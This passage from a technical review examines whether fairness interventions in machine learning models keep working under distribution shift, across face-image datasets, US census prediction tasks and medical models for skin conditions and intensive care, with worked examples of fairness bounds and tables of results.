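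Fair training may carry over better in the opposite direction, from FairFace to UTKFace. *Evaluating Fairness Regularization in Convolutional Neural Networks for Demographic Bias Reduction* (2026), a study in a student journal, reports that adding a fairness penalty during training on FairFace reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups from 15 to 6 points on UTKFace, and from 6–8 to 3 points on FairFace itself. FairFace might be a better training set because it is larger and aims for racial balance, but one small study is weak evidence for this.

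### When the theory guarantees fairness

An and colleagues' theorem gives sufficient conditions for a small gap. It treats each combination of gender and race as a group and assumes no image could belong to two groups. The teacher must misclassify less than a third of each group, and its error rates for any two groups can differ by at most γ. The new model's predictions can differ from the teacher's on at most a share μ of each group, where μ is no larger than the teacher's lowest group error rate.

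The images in each group must also be well connected. Two images are neighbours if permitted alterations can make them nearly identical. The theorem requires the neighbours of any small set of images in a group to make up at least c times the set's share of the group, where c is more than 3. For example, if c is 5, the neighbours of any 4% of the images of Black women must make up at least 20% of those images. Correct labels can then spread from UTKFace images to similar FairFace images, and from those to others.

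Finally, let r be the share of unstable images in the worst group, meaning images for which some permitted alteration changes the model's prediction. The theorem then gives:

AOD ≤ 2 / (c − 1) × (γ + μ + c × r)

With c = 5, γ = 0.02, μ = 0.05 and r = 0.03, the limit is 0.5 × (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.11. If r rises to 0.10, the limit rises to 0.285, which is why the method tries to make predictions stable in every group and not just on average. When An and colleagues measured stability on FairFace, the groups with more stable predictions also had higher accuracy.

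However, the limit applies only to an equal mixture of source and target. A model that favours white people on UTKFace and Black people on FairFace could have a small gap on the mixture. If the AOD is 0.02 on the source and at most 0.11 on the mixture, it could be as high as 2 × 0.11 + 0.02 = 0.24 on the target. A smaller source gap lowers the limit on the target gap, but doesn't replace testing on the target.

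The theorem no longer applies if the permitted alterations don't connect the two datasets. In the 3dshapes tests, An and colleagues cropped and padded the images, which changes an object's apparent size, the factor that differed in the domain shift. Their method did well under all four shifts. No set of alterations matches the difference between UTKFace and FairFace so closely. With only cropping and flipping allowed, the LAFTR version was 77.3% accurate on FairFace, compared with 85.5% for the full set. Its AOD also fell, to 4.27%, so a fairness gap can stay small on a new dataset even when accuracy drops.

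The connections can also link the wrong groups, because changing the colours of a photograph may change a person's apparent race. An and colleagues tested 14 alterations separately. The three they suspected of changing apparent race gave the largest gaps on FairFace, between 8.2% and 8.8%, while the other 11 gave gaps between 3.7% and 7.5%. The researchers left those three out of their main experiments.

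The theory assumes that the correct answer for a given image is the same in both datasets, which rules out concept shift. That assumption is reasonable for gender labels on photographs, but less so for a model that predicts who will do well in a job.

### Whether the bias stays in the same place

Because An and colleagues trained whole networks, their results don't show whether the weights that FairFLRep would select on UTKFace are also the right ones to change for FairFace. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examines a similar question for CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers. An existing fix, SFID, finds the positions in each list that are most informative about gender and replaces their values.

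Of the 50 most informative positions on FairFace, 24 were also in the top 50 on FACET, another dataset of images of people. That is about five times the overlap expected by chance, but a fix that relied on the FairFace positions would miss more than half of FACET's top 50. Among the top 100 from each, 40 matched. Noise in the search may explain some of the mismatch, and comparing two random halves of FairFace would show how much. SFID changes a model's representations rather than its weights, but the result gives reason to doubt that faults located on one face dataset will match those on another.

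An approach closer to weight repair would adjust a few weights for each new population. *Sparse Parameter Adaptation for Fair Model Transfer Across Domains*, by Baharlouei and Ahmadi, proposes a penalty that keeps most weights unchanged while a fair model adapts to the target domain. The method needs only a limited number of unlabelled target examples and none of the original training data, whereas An and colleagues' method trains on labelled source images throughout.

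### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

A model may encounter much larger shifts than the one between UTKFace and FairFace, which both consist of photographs. In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,000 faces from four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. At least three people labelled each image for characteristics such as sex, race and age, and the majority decided each label. The models predicted whether a person was elderly, and Lin and colleagues compared the results between men and women, and between Black people and everyone else.

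They ran two kinds of fairness test. In the first, a same-setting test, they split all the images at random regardless of domain, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. In the second, they trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, repeating this with each domain as the target and averaging the results. They also ran both tests on UTKFace and FairFace together, treating each collection as a domain in the second test. The table averages SPD and accuracy over all the methods in each test.

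| Images | Groups compared | SPD, mixed → unseen domain | Accuracy, mixed → unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face4FairShifts | Men and women | 0.08 → 0.14 | 76.6% → 79.3% |
| Face4FairShifts | Black people and others | 0.15 → 0.17 | 74.8% → 72.7% |
| UTKFace and FairFace | Men and women | 0.02 → 0.10 | 82.5% → 85.9% |
| UTKFace and FairFace | Black people and others | 0.10 → 0.14 | 83.7% → 77.5% |

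The gaps were larger on unseen domains in all four comparisons. In three of them, even the best method on unseen domains had a larger SPD than the worst method on mixed domains. Higher accuracy did not mean smaller gaps, since accuracy was also higher on unseen domains in both comparisons of men and women.

But the shift may not account for the whole difference, because the two tests used entirely different methods. SPD also depends on how many people in each group are elderly, which can vary between domains. If elderly men are more common in photographs and elderly women in cartoons, the differences partly cancel when the domains are mixed, but not when the absolute gap is calculated separately for each domain. Neither fairness test included a model without a fairness fix, so the results can't show how much of any improvement carried over.

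For the same reason, a method's rank on mixed domains can't be compared with its rank on unseen domains. Lin and colleagues tested five methods on mixed domains and six others on unseen ones. None of the 11 methods is a weight repair.

The ranking on unseen domains changed with the dataset. Of the six methods, An and colleagues' had the smallest SPD between men and women on UTKFace and FairFace (0.082) but came fourth on Face4FairShifts (0.142). Another method, EIIL, had the smallest SPD for race on UTKFace and FairFace (0.103, compared with 0.140 for the next best) but also came fourth on Face4FairShifts (0.169). Some of the researchers who built Face4FairShifts also helped develop FEDORA and FLAIR, the two methods with the smallest SPD on it.

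An and colleagues' method may also have been at a disadvantage, because it normally trains on unlabelled images from the target domain. The test on unseen domains does not allow this, so Lin and colleagues presumably ran the method without those images.

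## Income and student predictions carried to other populations

UTKFace and FairFace differ both in how the photographs were collected and in who appears in them. Census surveys vary much less in how they are collected, because the same agency asks people in every state the same questions each year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) turned American surveys into prediction tasks, so researchers can train a model on one state or year and test it on another. They tested fairness fixes to the training data, the training process and the outputs, but not weight repair.

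### The census tasks

Ding and colleagues built five tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. A model has to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has public health insurance, has stayed at the same address for a year, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018.

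"Retiring Adult: New Datasets for Fair Machine Learning" proposes replacements for the Adult dataset, which comes from a 1994 survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. That was a high income in 1994. About 76% of people earned less, including 88% of Black people and 89% of women, so a model can be right about most Black people and women by always predicting a low income. A logistic regression trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women, whereas models often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

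Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with each person's exact income and moved the threshold. Equalising the groups reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. NeuFair, FairFLRep and ProF, which earlier sections describe, were all tested on Adult, so the accuracy they lost there may understate what they would lose on a more evenly divided outcome.

Using a newer and much larger dataset did not reduce the unfairness either. The 1994 data had about 50,000 records, and the 2018 income task had 1.6 million. From the older data to the newer, a model's true positive rate rose from 58.0% to 66.5% for white people and from 46.5% to 51.7% for Black people, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points.

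### From one state to another

For their main experiments, Ding and colleagues used gradient boosted decision trees, a model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They compared selection rates by race, meaning the share of each racial group that the model predicted to have an income over $50,000.

The fixes' results varied between states even when each fix was made and tested in the same state. LFR, which re-encodes the training data to hide which group a person belongs to, reduced the gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Setting a separate threshold for each group lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

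Ding and colleagues then tested models with and without group thresholds on the other states. Accuracy and the gap both varied widely, and either could rise or fall. A model whose thresholds gave equal selection rates in its original state could give unequal rates in another. This is probably because, as in the constructed example with the middle band, the effect of lowering a threshold depends on how many people score just below it. They plotted these results state by state but did not calculate what share of the improvement remained in each state.

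Some of the variation may be noise, because several states have few Black residents.

A company with many branches must also choose between one fairness fix for the whole country and a separate fix for each branch. Ding and colleagues compared the two on the national income task. The gap here is the white selection rate minus the Black selection rate, in percentage points.

| Fix | One model for the country: accuracy, gap | One model per state: accuracy, gap |
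|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7%, 17.7 | 82.8%, 16.9 |
| LFR | 78.7%, 16.6 | 79.4%, 14.0 |
| Group thresholds | 79.2%, 0.3 | 80.2%, −0.6 |

Local fixes gave more accurate predictions, and LFR also reduced the gap by more. But large gaps in individual states can cancel out in the national figures. A national gap of 0.3 points could combine a 10-point gap in favour of white people in one state with a similar gap in favour of Black people in another.

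Equal rates within every state can still leave a national gap, just as equal treatment under the same lighting could still leave an overall gap in the face example. Differences in where Black and white people live could therefore produce the −0.6 in the table.

*ShapShift* (2026) uses the same data to explain why predictions change between places. It divides the change in a model's average prediction among subgroups of the population. Its experiments cover 250 shifts, such as Texas in 2015 to Michigan in 2017. The models were trained on both populations in each pair, so the experiments test the explanations and not whether a model transfers. A fairness gap changes when one group's average prediction moves more than the other's. An average for the whole population can't explain that, but running the method separately for each group might.

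### From one year to another

Testing models on later years made much less difference than testing them in other places. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates stayed almost constant, both without a fix and with each of the three they tried, so the fixes kept nearly all of their improvement.

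*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) may help explain the difference. It used a statistical test to score how far each column of the income data had shifted. Between states, the score was 0.255 for race and about 0.036 for working hours, but only 0.0001 for the income label. Within a state over time, the label had the highest score, at 0.1, while every other column scored below 0.01.

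If people's jobs, education and hours hardly change, a fixed model keeps making nearly the same decisions, so the gap in selection rates (SPD) stays the same. But rising wages take more people past $50,000, which makes some of the old predictions wrong. This would explain why accuracy fell while SPD remained stable, but not why the gap in true positive rates also stayed the same.

This result is limited because the United States had no recession between 2014 and 2018, and national averages can hide changes within a state. Chen and colleagues compared men and women state by state and illustrate how a model from 2014 could have a larger gap in 2018. A fix that lasted four years nationally may not last that long at one branch.

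### A limit on how far the gap can grow

Instead of waiting to see what happens at a branch, a company might calculate the worst gap that could occur there. Chen and colleagues derive limits of this kind for several types of shift. The simplest applies when the share of qualified people in each group changes, but by no more than a known amount. Write B for that amount. For two groups, the limit is:

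SPD on target ≤ SPD on source + B(men) × |TPR(men) − FPR(men)| + B(women) × |TPR(women) − FPR(women)|

The limit assumes that qualified women at the branch are like qualified women at head office, and likewise for the other combinations of sex and qualification.

In the shortlisting example, the true and false positive rates differ by 0.60 for men and 0.55 for women. If the SPD at head office is 0.18 and the share of qualified people can change by up to 10 percentage points in each group, the limit is 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.055 = 0.295.

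| Change in the share qualified | Men accepted | Women accepted | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 42% | 0.18 |
| Men up 10 points, women down 10 | 66% | 36.5% | 0.295 |
| Both up 10 points | 66% | 47.5% | 0.185 |
| Both down 10 points | 54% | 36.5% | 0.175 |

The gap reaches the limit when the groups move in opposite directions. If they move together, as they might in a boom or a recession, the gap barely changes, so the limit is far too high. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

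A repair reduces the SPD on the source but may barely change the other two terms. The earlier repair closed the gap at head office by giving women true and false positive rates of 90% and 40%. The limit at the branch is 0 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, so the repaired model could still fail a standard of 0.10. The two terms shrink only if the model becomes worse at telling qualified from unqualified people, and a model that accepted people at random would be unaffected by this kind of shift.

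Chen and colleagues tested how tight the limits are in practice by training income classifiers with a range of thresholds for men and women. When they moved the classifiers from 2014 data to 2018 data within a state, the limit was higher than the actual change in the gap but of the same order of magnitude, so it could still have been several times too high. If the workers changed as little as the scores suggest, the actual change would be small even where the formula allows a large one.

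For moves between states, they used another limit, which assumes that the mix of people changes but the relation between their details and their income does not. The amount it adds for each group is:

√(selection rate × (1 − selection rate) × variance of the weights)

A weight is how common a kind of person is in the target population divided by how common that kind is in the source population. Suppose the model selects half of a group, and half of the group's members are of kinds 20% more common at the branch than in the source, while the rest are of kinds 20% less common. The variance of the weights is then 0.04, and the group adds √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.10 to the limit. Two such groups would add 0.20, which would make the limit useless to most companies. On the census data, Chen and colleagues found this limit useful for only some of the thresholds.

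Both formulas also need an estimate of how large the shift will be. A company that has never operated in the new area would have to guess, and the limit is no more reliable than the guess. The company also can't just add the two limits when both kinds of shift occur, because it would need to know about the population after one shift but before the other.

### A test that can reject every model

A company can calculate a limit for a model it already has, or it can use a training method that returns a model only if the model passes a fairness test for the new population. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a family of such methods, called Shifty, in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*. They consider cases where the proportions of demographic groups change but the mix of people within each group stays the same.

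A change only in the proportions of men and women leaves the gap between them as it was, but a change in some other attribute can matter, as with the mix of bright and dim photographs. Suppose a university uses a model to predict which applicants will do well, and wants to select men and women at similar rates. Men and women are equally common among applicants from state schools and among those from private schools. The model selects these shares:

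| Type of school | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| State | 34% | 40% |
| Private | 66% | 60% |

If half the applicants come from each type of school, the model selects 50% of women and 50% of men. If 80% come from state schools, it selects 40.4% of women and 44% of men, a gap of 3.6 percentage points.

Shifty deals with this in four steps, which *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes:

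1. It divides the source data into two blocks.
2. It trains a candidate model on the first block.
3. It uses the second block and the proportions expected in the new population to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's unfairness there, at a chosen level of confidence.
4. It returns the candidate if the limit is acceptable. Otherwise it returns no model.

The third step allows for sampling error as well as the new proportions. In a simple version of the test, the university might require 95% confidence that men's selection rate will exceed women's by no more than 5 points. It estimates the gap by giving more weight to the records from state schools, then adds 1.645 standard errors. The figures in the table are for a second block with equal numbers of each combination of sex and school, and with the observed rates given above.

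| Share from state schools | Estimated gap | Upper limit, 2,000 records | Upper limit, 20,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the source | 0 points | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 80%, as in the target | 3.6 points | 7.7 points | 4.9 points |

With only 2,000 records, an ordinary test, which assumes that the proportions will stay the same, would approve the model. The test for the new population would reject it because the estimated gap, though below 5 points, is too uncertain. With 20,000 records, the model would pass that test too.

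If the university knows only that between 40% and 80% of applicants will come from state schools, the test uses the worst case in that range. Here the worst case is 80%, so the limits stay at 7.7 and 4.9 points. Widening the range can raise the limit but never lower it, so a company that knows little about its new population will find it harder to get a model.

### How Shifty performed

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on Adult and on the entrance exams and later results of university students in Brazil. They report that its models stayed fair after demographic shifts, unlike those from existing methods, and that with enough data they were no less accurate. They published the results only as graphs, so it is hard to say exactly how much more often the ordinary guarantees failed.

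*[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Shifty experiments using the original code with small adjustments. The results supported the fairness guarantee for both known proportions and ranges, but could not confirm that Shifty lost no accuracy. Shifty and the rival methods used different kinds of classifier and different ways of searching for weights, so either of these, rather than the fairness test, could explain a difference in accuracy.

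The guarantee limits how often Shifty returns an unfair model. Returning no model counts as success, so a method that never returned a model would satisfy it. In their 2026 experiments, Taturyan and colleagues found that Shifty returned no model in up to 5 of 10 runs at a given fairness tolerance, and they left those runs out of its average scores. This is reasonable for comparing the models a company would receive, but the averages don't reflect how often it would receive none.

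The experiments by Taturyan and colleagues also show why the source of the target data matters. For Adult and COMPAS, they simulated a new population by reweighting the same test records. If women make up a third of the records and half of the new population, each woman counts 1.5 times and each man 0.75 times. The people within each group stay the same, as Shifty assumes. For the census income task, they tested on separate states, where the people within each group can also differ. A guarantee that covers only changes in group proportions doesn't extend to those differences.

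A weight repair could replace the second step. The engineer would make the repair on one block of data and test it on the other, and the company would use the repaired model only if it passed. According to the survey, any method of training a fair classifier can supply the candidate. But trying repairs until one passes would weaken the guarantee. If ten repairs were all slightly too unfair, and each had a 5% chance of passing on fresh records, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed.

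### Estimating performance from incomplete records

A company often has some data from the new branch but doesn't know how the applicants there would perform in the job. It can still measure SPD, with and without a repair, but not EOD.

Even head office may know who is qualified only among the people it hired, and they are unlikely to be typical of all applicants. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) address both problems together by estimating a model's average loss on a target population with no known outcomes, using source data in which only some outcomes are known.

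One way to write their estimate is as a weighted average over the source. Each person with a known outcome gets this weight:

weight = (how common such people are on the target / how common they are on the source) / probability that the source records their outcome

For example, suppose recent graduates make up 10% of applicants at head office and 30% at the branch, and head office hired half of the graduates who applied. Each graduate with a known outcome then has a weight of (0.30 / 0.10) / 0.5 = 6, so a mistake the model makes about that person counts six times.

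Large weights make an estimate unstable because a few people can determine most of it. Ulichney and Coston therefore also predict the loss from each person's details, and use the weighted records to correct errors in that prediction. On intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true loss than those that corrected for only one of the two problems.

The method must assume that people with the same recorded details have the same chance of a good outcome at head office and at the branch. It must also assume that, among people with the same details, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest. This second assumption would probably be false if recruiters based their hiring partly on unrecorded interviews. Neither assumption can be checked from the available data. If head office never hired anyone like the branch's applicants, there are no outcomes to reweight.

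Ulichney and Coston estimate average loss, not a gap between groups. The same approach might give a true positive rate for each sex, by dividing the estimated share of applicants who are both qualified and shortlisted by the share who are qualified. These estimates would be less precise than those for the whole population, since each would use only part of the data.

### Treating a shift as a change in the weights

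None of these methods settles how to make a model's fairness less sensitive to a shift in the data. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, approached this problem by treating a change in the data as if it were a change in the model's weights.

Suppose an input has a weight of 0.3 and averages 2 among women at head office, so it adds 0.6 to their average score. At the branch, the input averages 1.5 among women, so it adds only 0.45. Reducing the weight to 0.225 would also make the input add 0.45 at head office, so an engineer could imitate this shift without any data from the branch.

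Jiang and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks. They argue that for any distribution shift, some change in the weights gives the same average loss on the source data as the original weights give on the target. However, two models with the same average loss can make different decisions and have very different fairness gaps. The proof also relies on an approximation that works best for small changes. The result is therefore a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will keep a model fair.

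Their method, robust fairness regularisation (RFR), uses the fact that a gap can grow only if at least one group's average prediction changes:

gap on target ≤ gap on source + change in average for women + change in average for men

During training, RFR searches for the small change in the weights that would most raise one group's average score, and does the same for the other group. It then penalises the sum of the two rises, along with the gap between the groups on the source data. This favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on either group's average. Like Chen and colleagues' limit, the sum can be too pessimistic, because the gap stays the same if both averages rise by the same amount.

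Jiang and colleagues tested RFR on census data, with models trained on Michigan and tested on California, and trained on 2016 and tested on 2018. The table shows accuracy and SPD between men and women on the target data for the income task, averaged over five runs. "Fairness penalty" means a penalty for SPD on the source data alone.

| Training | Michigan to California: accuracy, SPD | 2016 to 2018: accuracy, SPD |
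|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.6%, 5.2% | 77.8%, 3.3% |
| Fairness penalty | 75.5%, 2.9% | 77.7%, 2.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 73.4%, 1.0% | 75.9%, 2.4% |
| Fair consistency | 74.3%, 5.1% | 76.4%, 2.8% |
| RFR | 74.6%, 1.4% | 77.5%, 1.4% |

Compared with plain training, RFR reduced the gap by 74% in California and 58% in 2018, while the ordinary penalty reduced it by 45% and 36%. Some of the benefit of fair training on the source seems to carry over to the target even without special measures, and RFR adds to it. Without the gaps on the source, however, these results don't show what share of its improvement there each method kept on the target.

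Adversarial debiasing had a smaller gap than RFR in California but was less accurate. A heavier penalty generally reduces both the gap and the accuracy, so how the methods rank also depends on how strongly the researchers applied each one. Fair consistency, An and colleagues' method for face images, hardly reduced the gap in California. It relies on altering an example without changing the correct answer, which is easier with a photograph than with a record of someone's job and education.

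On the employment task, every gap was below 1.2%, so there was little unfairness to remove. Ding and colleagues' results varied so much from state to state that a test on one pair of states, with California as the target, can't show how RFR would do across the country.

RFR's advantage also shrank as the shift grew. Jiang and colleagues created artificial shifts in Adult by sampling people unevenly. Under the mildest shift, RFR had an SPD of 0.44%, compared with 0.83% for adversarial debiasing. Under the strongest, RFR had 1.75% and adversarial debiasing 1.28%. They attribute this to RFR's approximation, which suits mild shifts.

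The same idea suggests a test for weight repair. After choosing new weights, an engineer could change them slightly in many directions and measure the gap each time. Suppose one candidate repair has a gap of 0 that rises to 0.08 after a small change, and another has a gap of 0.01 that never rises above 0.03. FairFLRep would choose the first, because it uses only the gap on the repair data, but the second might be safer for a branch. To save time, an engineer could test only the best few candidates. Jiang and colleagues worked with fair training, and whether this test would help a repair carry over to other populations remains untested.

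Testing only small weight changes would miss some important shifts. In the earlier example, the neuron that responds to career breaks stays at 0 at a branch where nobody has had one. To imitate this at head office, the engineer would have to set the neuron's outgoing weight to 0, which may be a much larger change than any in the test.

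## Skin images and health records from other hospitals

Jiang and colleagues tried to prepare a model for many possible shifts. A hospital that already has data from a new site can instead identify what has changed there and look for a matching remedy. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed tests to identify such changes and applied them to two medical models whose fairness changed at a new site. They also tried an output fix and a change in the training data, but not weight repair.

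### A skin model in three settings

One model uses a patient's age, sex and one to six photographs to choose among 26 skin conditions and an "other" category. Schrouff and colleagues trained ten versions of it on 12,024 cases from an American service that diagnoses patients remotely. They tested them on 1,924 other cases from the same service, 1,843 from remote dermatology in Colombia, and 21,661 from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table gives top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition is among the model's first three suggestions.

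| Patients | United States (source) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 89.0% | 79.0% | 72.1% |
| Men | 87.8% | 79.9% | 69.8% |
| Aged 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| Aged 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Aged 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| Aged 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest age gap | 1.1 points | 12.9 points | 21.3 points |

The model appeared fair to every age group on the same-setting test. In the Australian and New Zealand clinics, it was almost as accurate for the youngest adults as in the United States, but more than 21 points less accurate for the oldest. The gap between men and women stayed below 2.5 points everywhere, so a stable result for one sensitive attribute does not guarantee a stable result for another.

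The overall gap in the American data was small, but the gaps within some conditions were larger. Among patients with moles, accuracy differed by 24 points between age groups, though Schrouff and colleagues had few such cases. In the Australian and New Zealand data, this gap was 39 points. For seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth common in later life, the age gap was 4 points in the American data and 32 in the Australian and New Zealand data, where the model did better on older patients. A different mix of conditions can change the overall gap, as with the bright and dim face photographs, but the gaps within single conditions changed too, so the mix can't be the whole explanation.

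### Drawing a shift as a diagram

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. The diagram for the skin model has arrows from age and sex to the condition and to the photographs, because age and sex influence which conditions people get and how their skin looks. It also has an arrow from the condition to the photographs, because the condition influences what they show.

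Schrouff and colleagues add the site as another variable. An arrow from the site to a variable means the variable can differ between sites even among patients who are alike in everything else that directly influences it.

| Arrow | What differs between sites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Site → age and sex | Who the patients are | One clinic has older patients |
| Site → condition | How common a condition is among people of the same age and sex, or how doctors label it | A cancer clinic sees more melanoma |
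| Site → photographs | How the same condition looks in similar patients | One clinic uses a different camera |

A condition can be more common at one site even without an arrow from the site to the condition. For example, the site may affect the condition only through age, because its patients are older and the condition becomes more common with age. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a substantial assumption. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), which uses similar diagrams, states more generally that missing arrows express which variables are independent of one another.

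The diagram also shows which shifts can change a fairness gap. An arrow from the site to the photographs means that both SPD and the error-rate gaps can change, because the model may treat similar patients with the same condition differently at the two sites.

### Testing each arrow

Suppose 80% of patients at one hospital are under 50, but only 20% at another. A condition affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older patients at both hospitals. The overall rate is 14% at the first hospital and 26% at the second only because their patients differ in age.

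Giving the two age groups equal weight at each hospital tests whether the site directly affects the condition. At the younger hospital, each patient under 50 counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each older patient 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. Both hospitals then have a rate of 20%, so the site affects age but doesn't directly affect the condition. If the condition affected 40% of older patients at the older hospital, the weighted rate there would be 25%, and the diagram would need an arrow from the site to the condition.

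Schrouff and colleagues do the same with many variables at once. For each variable in the diagram, they:

1. train a classifier to guess a patient's site from the variables with arrows into the one they are testing;
2. use its guesses to weight the patients, so that those variables match across the sites;
3. compare the weighted averages of the tested variable with a standard statistical test;
4. repeat the comparison on resampled data and combine the results.

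A photograph has too many pixels to compare one by one, so the test compares the outputs of a model trained on the American data. The test can't detect any change in the photographs that doesn't affect those outputs.

The site affected all three parts of the skin data. The median patient age was 44 in Colombia and 40 in the United States. Among patients matched on age and sex, 3 of the 27 condition categories still differed in frequency, and the photographs still differed when patients were also matched on condition. In the Australian and New Zealand data, 25 of the 27 categories differed, but that sample is almost 12 times as large as the Colombian one, so the test could detect much smaller differences.

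Schrouff and colleagues also checked the test on changes they made themselves. When they compared the American data with itself, the test gave false alarms in 2% to 8.5% of runs, against a target of 5%. When they removed younger acne patients, it correctly found changes in age and conditions but not in photographs.

In another, less reassuring check, Schrouff and colleagues shuffled the condition labels at random, and the test found changes in 19 of the 27 categories but none in the photographs. They expected no change in the photographs because they had not altered any. But shuffling puts the label "acne" on photographs of eczema, so the photographs that go with each label do change. The test did not detect this, perhaps because it compares only averages. They recommend using the test to find possible problems, not to prove that something has stayed the same.

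Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that such tests can be invalid when the data are a biased selection of the population, unless the researcher makes explicit assumptions about how the selection happened. The same is true of comparing accuracy between groups.

### An output fix in intensive care

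The other model predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days, using records from the first 24 hours. The data come from a single American medical centre between 2001 and 2012. Schrouff and colleagues trained the model on patients from general medical, surgical and trauma units and tested it on patients from two heart units. The source data included 17,641 patients and the target data included 10,442.

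Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 79.7%, but the gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and heart units, though patients aged 45 to 64 were 5.2 points below the best-served group in the general units and only 1.0 point below it in the heart units.

Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's outputs in two ways, to equalise either selection rates or error rates across age groups in the general units. The table uses the share kept from the earlier comparison of source and target. AOD is the average of the two error-rate gaps.

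| Aim of the fix | Gap measured | General units, before → after | Heart units, before → after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | SPD | 0.050 → 0.00001 | 0.066 → 0.078 | −24% |
| Equal error rates | AOD | About 0.05 → 0.00001 | 0.05 → 0.16 | About −220% |
| Equal error rates | Accuracy | 7.4 → 0.8 points | 7.0 → 11.4 points | −67% |

The fix worked almost perfectly on the source data but made the model less fair on the target data. The rise in SPD is within the variation between versions of the model, but the rise in AOD is well outside it. The fix probably overcorrected on the target data because it was designed for a different pattern of age differences, as in the constructed example with many middle scores.

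The tests again found several changes at once. The heart units had older patients and more men (65% compared with 50%). Patients there also had different earlier illnesses and received different treatments, even after matching. The tests found no direct effect on laboratory results or length of stay, but Schrouff and colleagues warn that the tests may have missed one. A classifier could identify the type of unit from the matching variables with 87% accuracy, so few patients were comparable. The data also did not include the reason for admission, which influences almost everything else in the diagram.

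### Why a remedy for one shift fails under several

If only the proportions of the groups change, a model that is fair on the source data should stay fair on the target data. If only disease rates change, a hospital can estimate the new rates from the model's predictions and adjust for them.

Suppose a model flags 80% of people who have a condition and 10% of those who don't. At a new hospital it flags 24% of older patients. If p is the share of these patients who have the condition, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24, so p is 20%.

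Now suppose the new hospital also has a worse camera, and the model flags only 60% of older patients with the condition. If 28% of older patients have the condition, the model flags 0.6 × 28% + 0.1 × 72% = 24% of them, as before. The hospital would still calculate that 20% have the condition and adjust for the wrong rate. If the camera did not affect photographs of younger patients, the true positive rates would now differ by 20 points between the age groups, and the adjustment would not reveal this.

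More varied training data did not solve the problem either. Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian and New Zealand cases to the American ones, which roughly doubled the training set, and tested the new model in Colombia. The largest gap between age groups there was 11.4 points on the stricter measure of whether the model's first suggestion was correct, compared with 11.5 for the model trained on American cases alone. The combined data still differed from the Colombian data in age, conditions and photographs.

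They did not train a model on Colombian cases, so T\*, the gap after a local fix, is unknown. Some of the age gap might remain even after such a fix. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model will generally not be equally accurate for groups whose health differs, for example because one group has more conditions that are hard to diagnose. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a skin model on 2,500 cases from 22 Californian clinics and found that its errors were associated with several categories of condition but not with demographic factors.

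*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) estimates how much each change contributes to a performance gap. It reweights the training data to imitate one change at a time, such as a new style of labelling with the same scanners. These estimates would help a hospital decide which problem to tackle first.

### Choosing inputs that a shift doesn't affect

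A hospital may also be able to avoid the problem by leaving out the inputs that change. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, first posted in 2019, use a causal diagram to choose a set of inputs that meets two conditions:

- Patients with the same values of these inputs have the same chance of the outcome at every site.
- Among patients with the same group and outcome, these inputs have the same distribution at every site.

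Under the second condition, the error-rate gaps on the target equal those on the source. This holds regardless of how the model's weights were set, so it would also apply to a repaired model that used only these inputs. For SPD to match, the distribution of inputs within each group, across all outcomes, must be the same on the source and the target.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated flu test. Age and exposure to the virus influence who gets flu, and flu raises body temperature. The sites differ in their patients' ages and in how accurately they measure temperature. The method keeps age and exposure and drops temperature.

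When the shift was large, a model trained without temperature stayed accurate but was less fair than one that used all three inputs. Adding a fairness constraint during training made the model much fairer and kept most of the accuracy. When the shift was small, dropping temperature reduced accuracy and brought little benefit.

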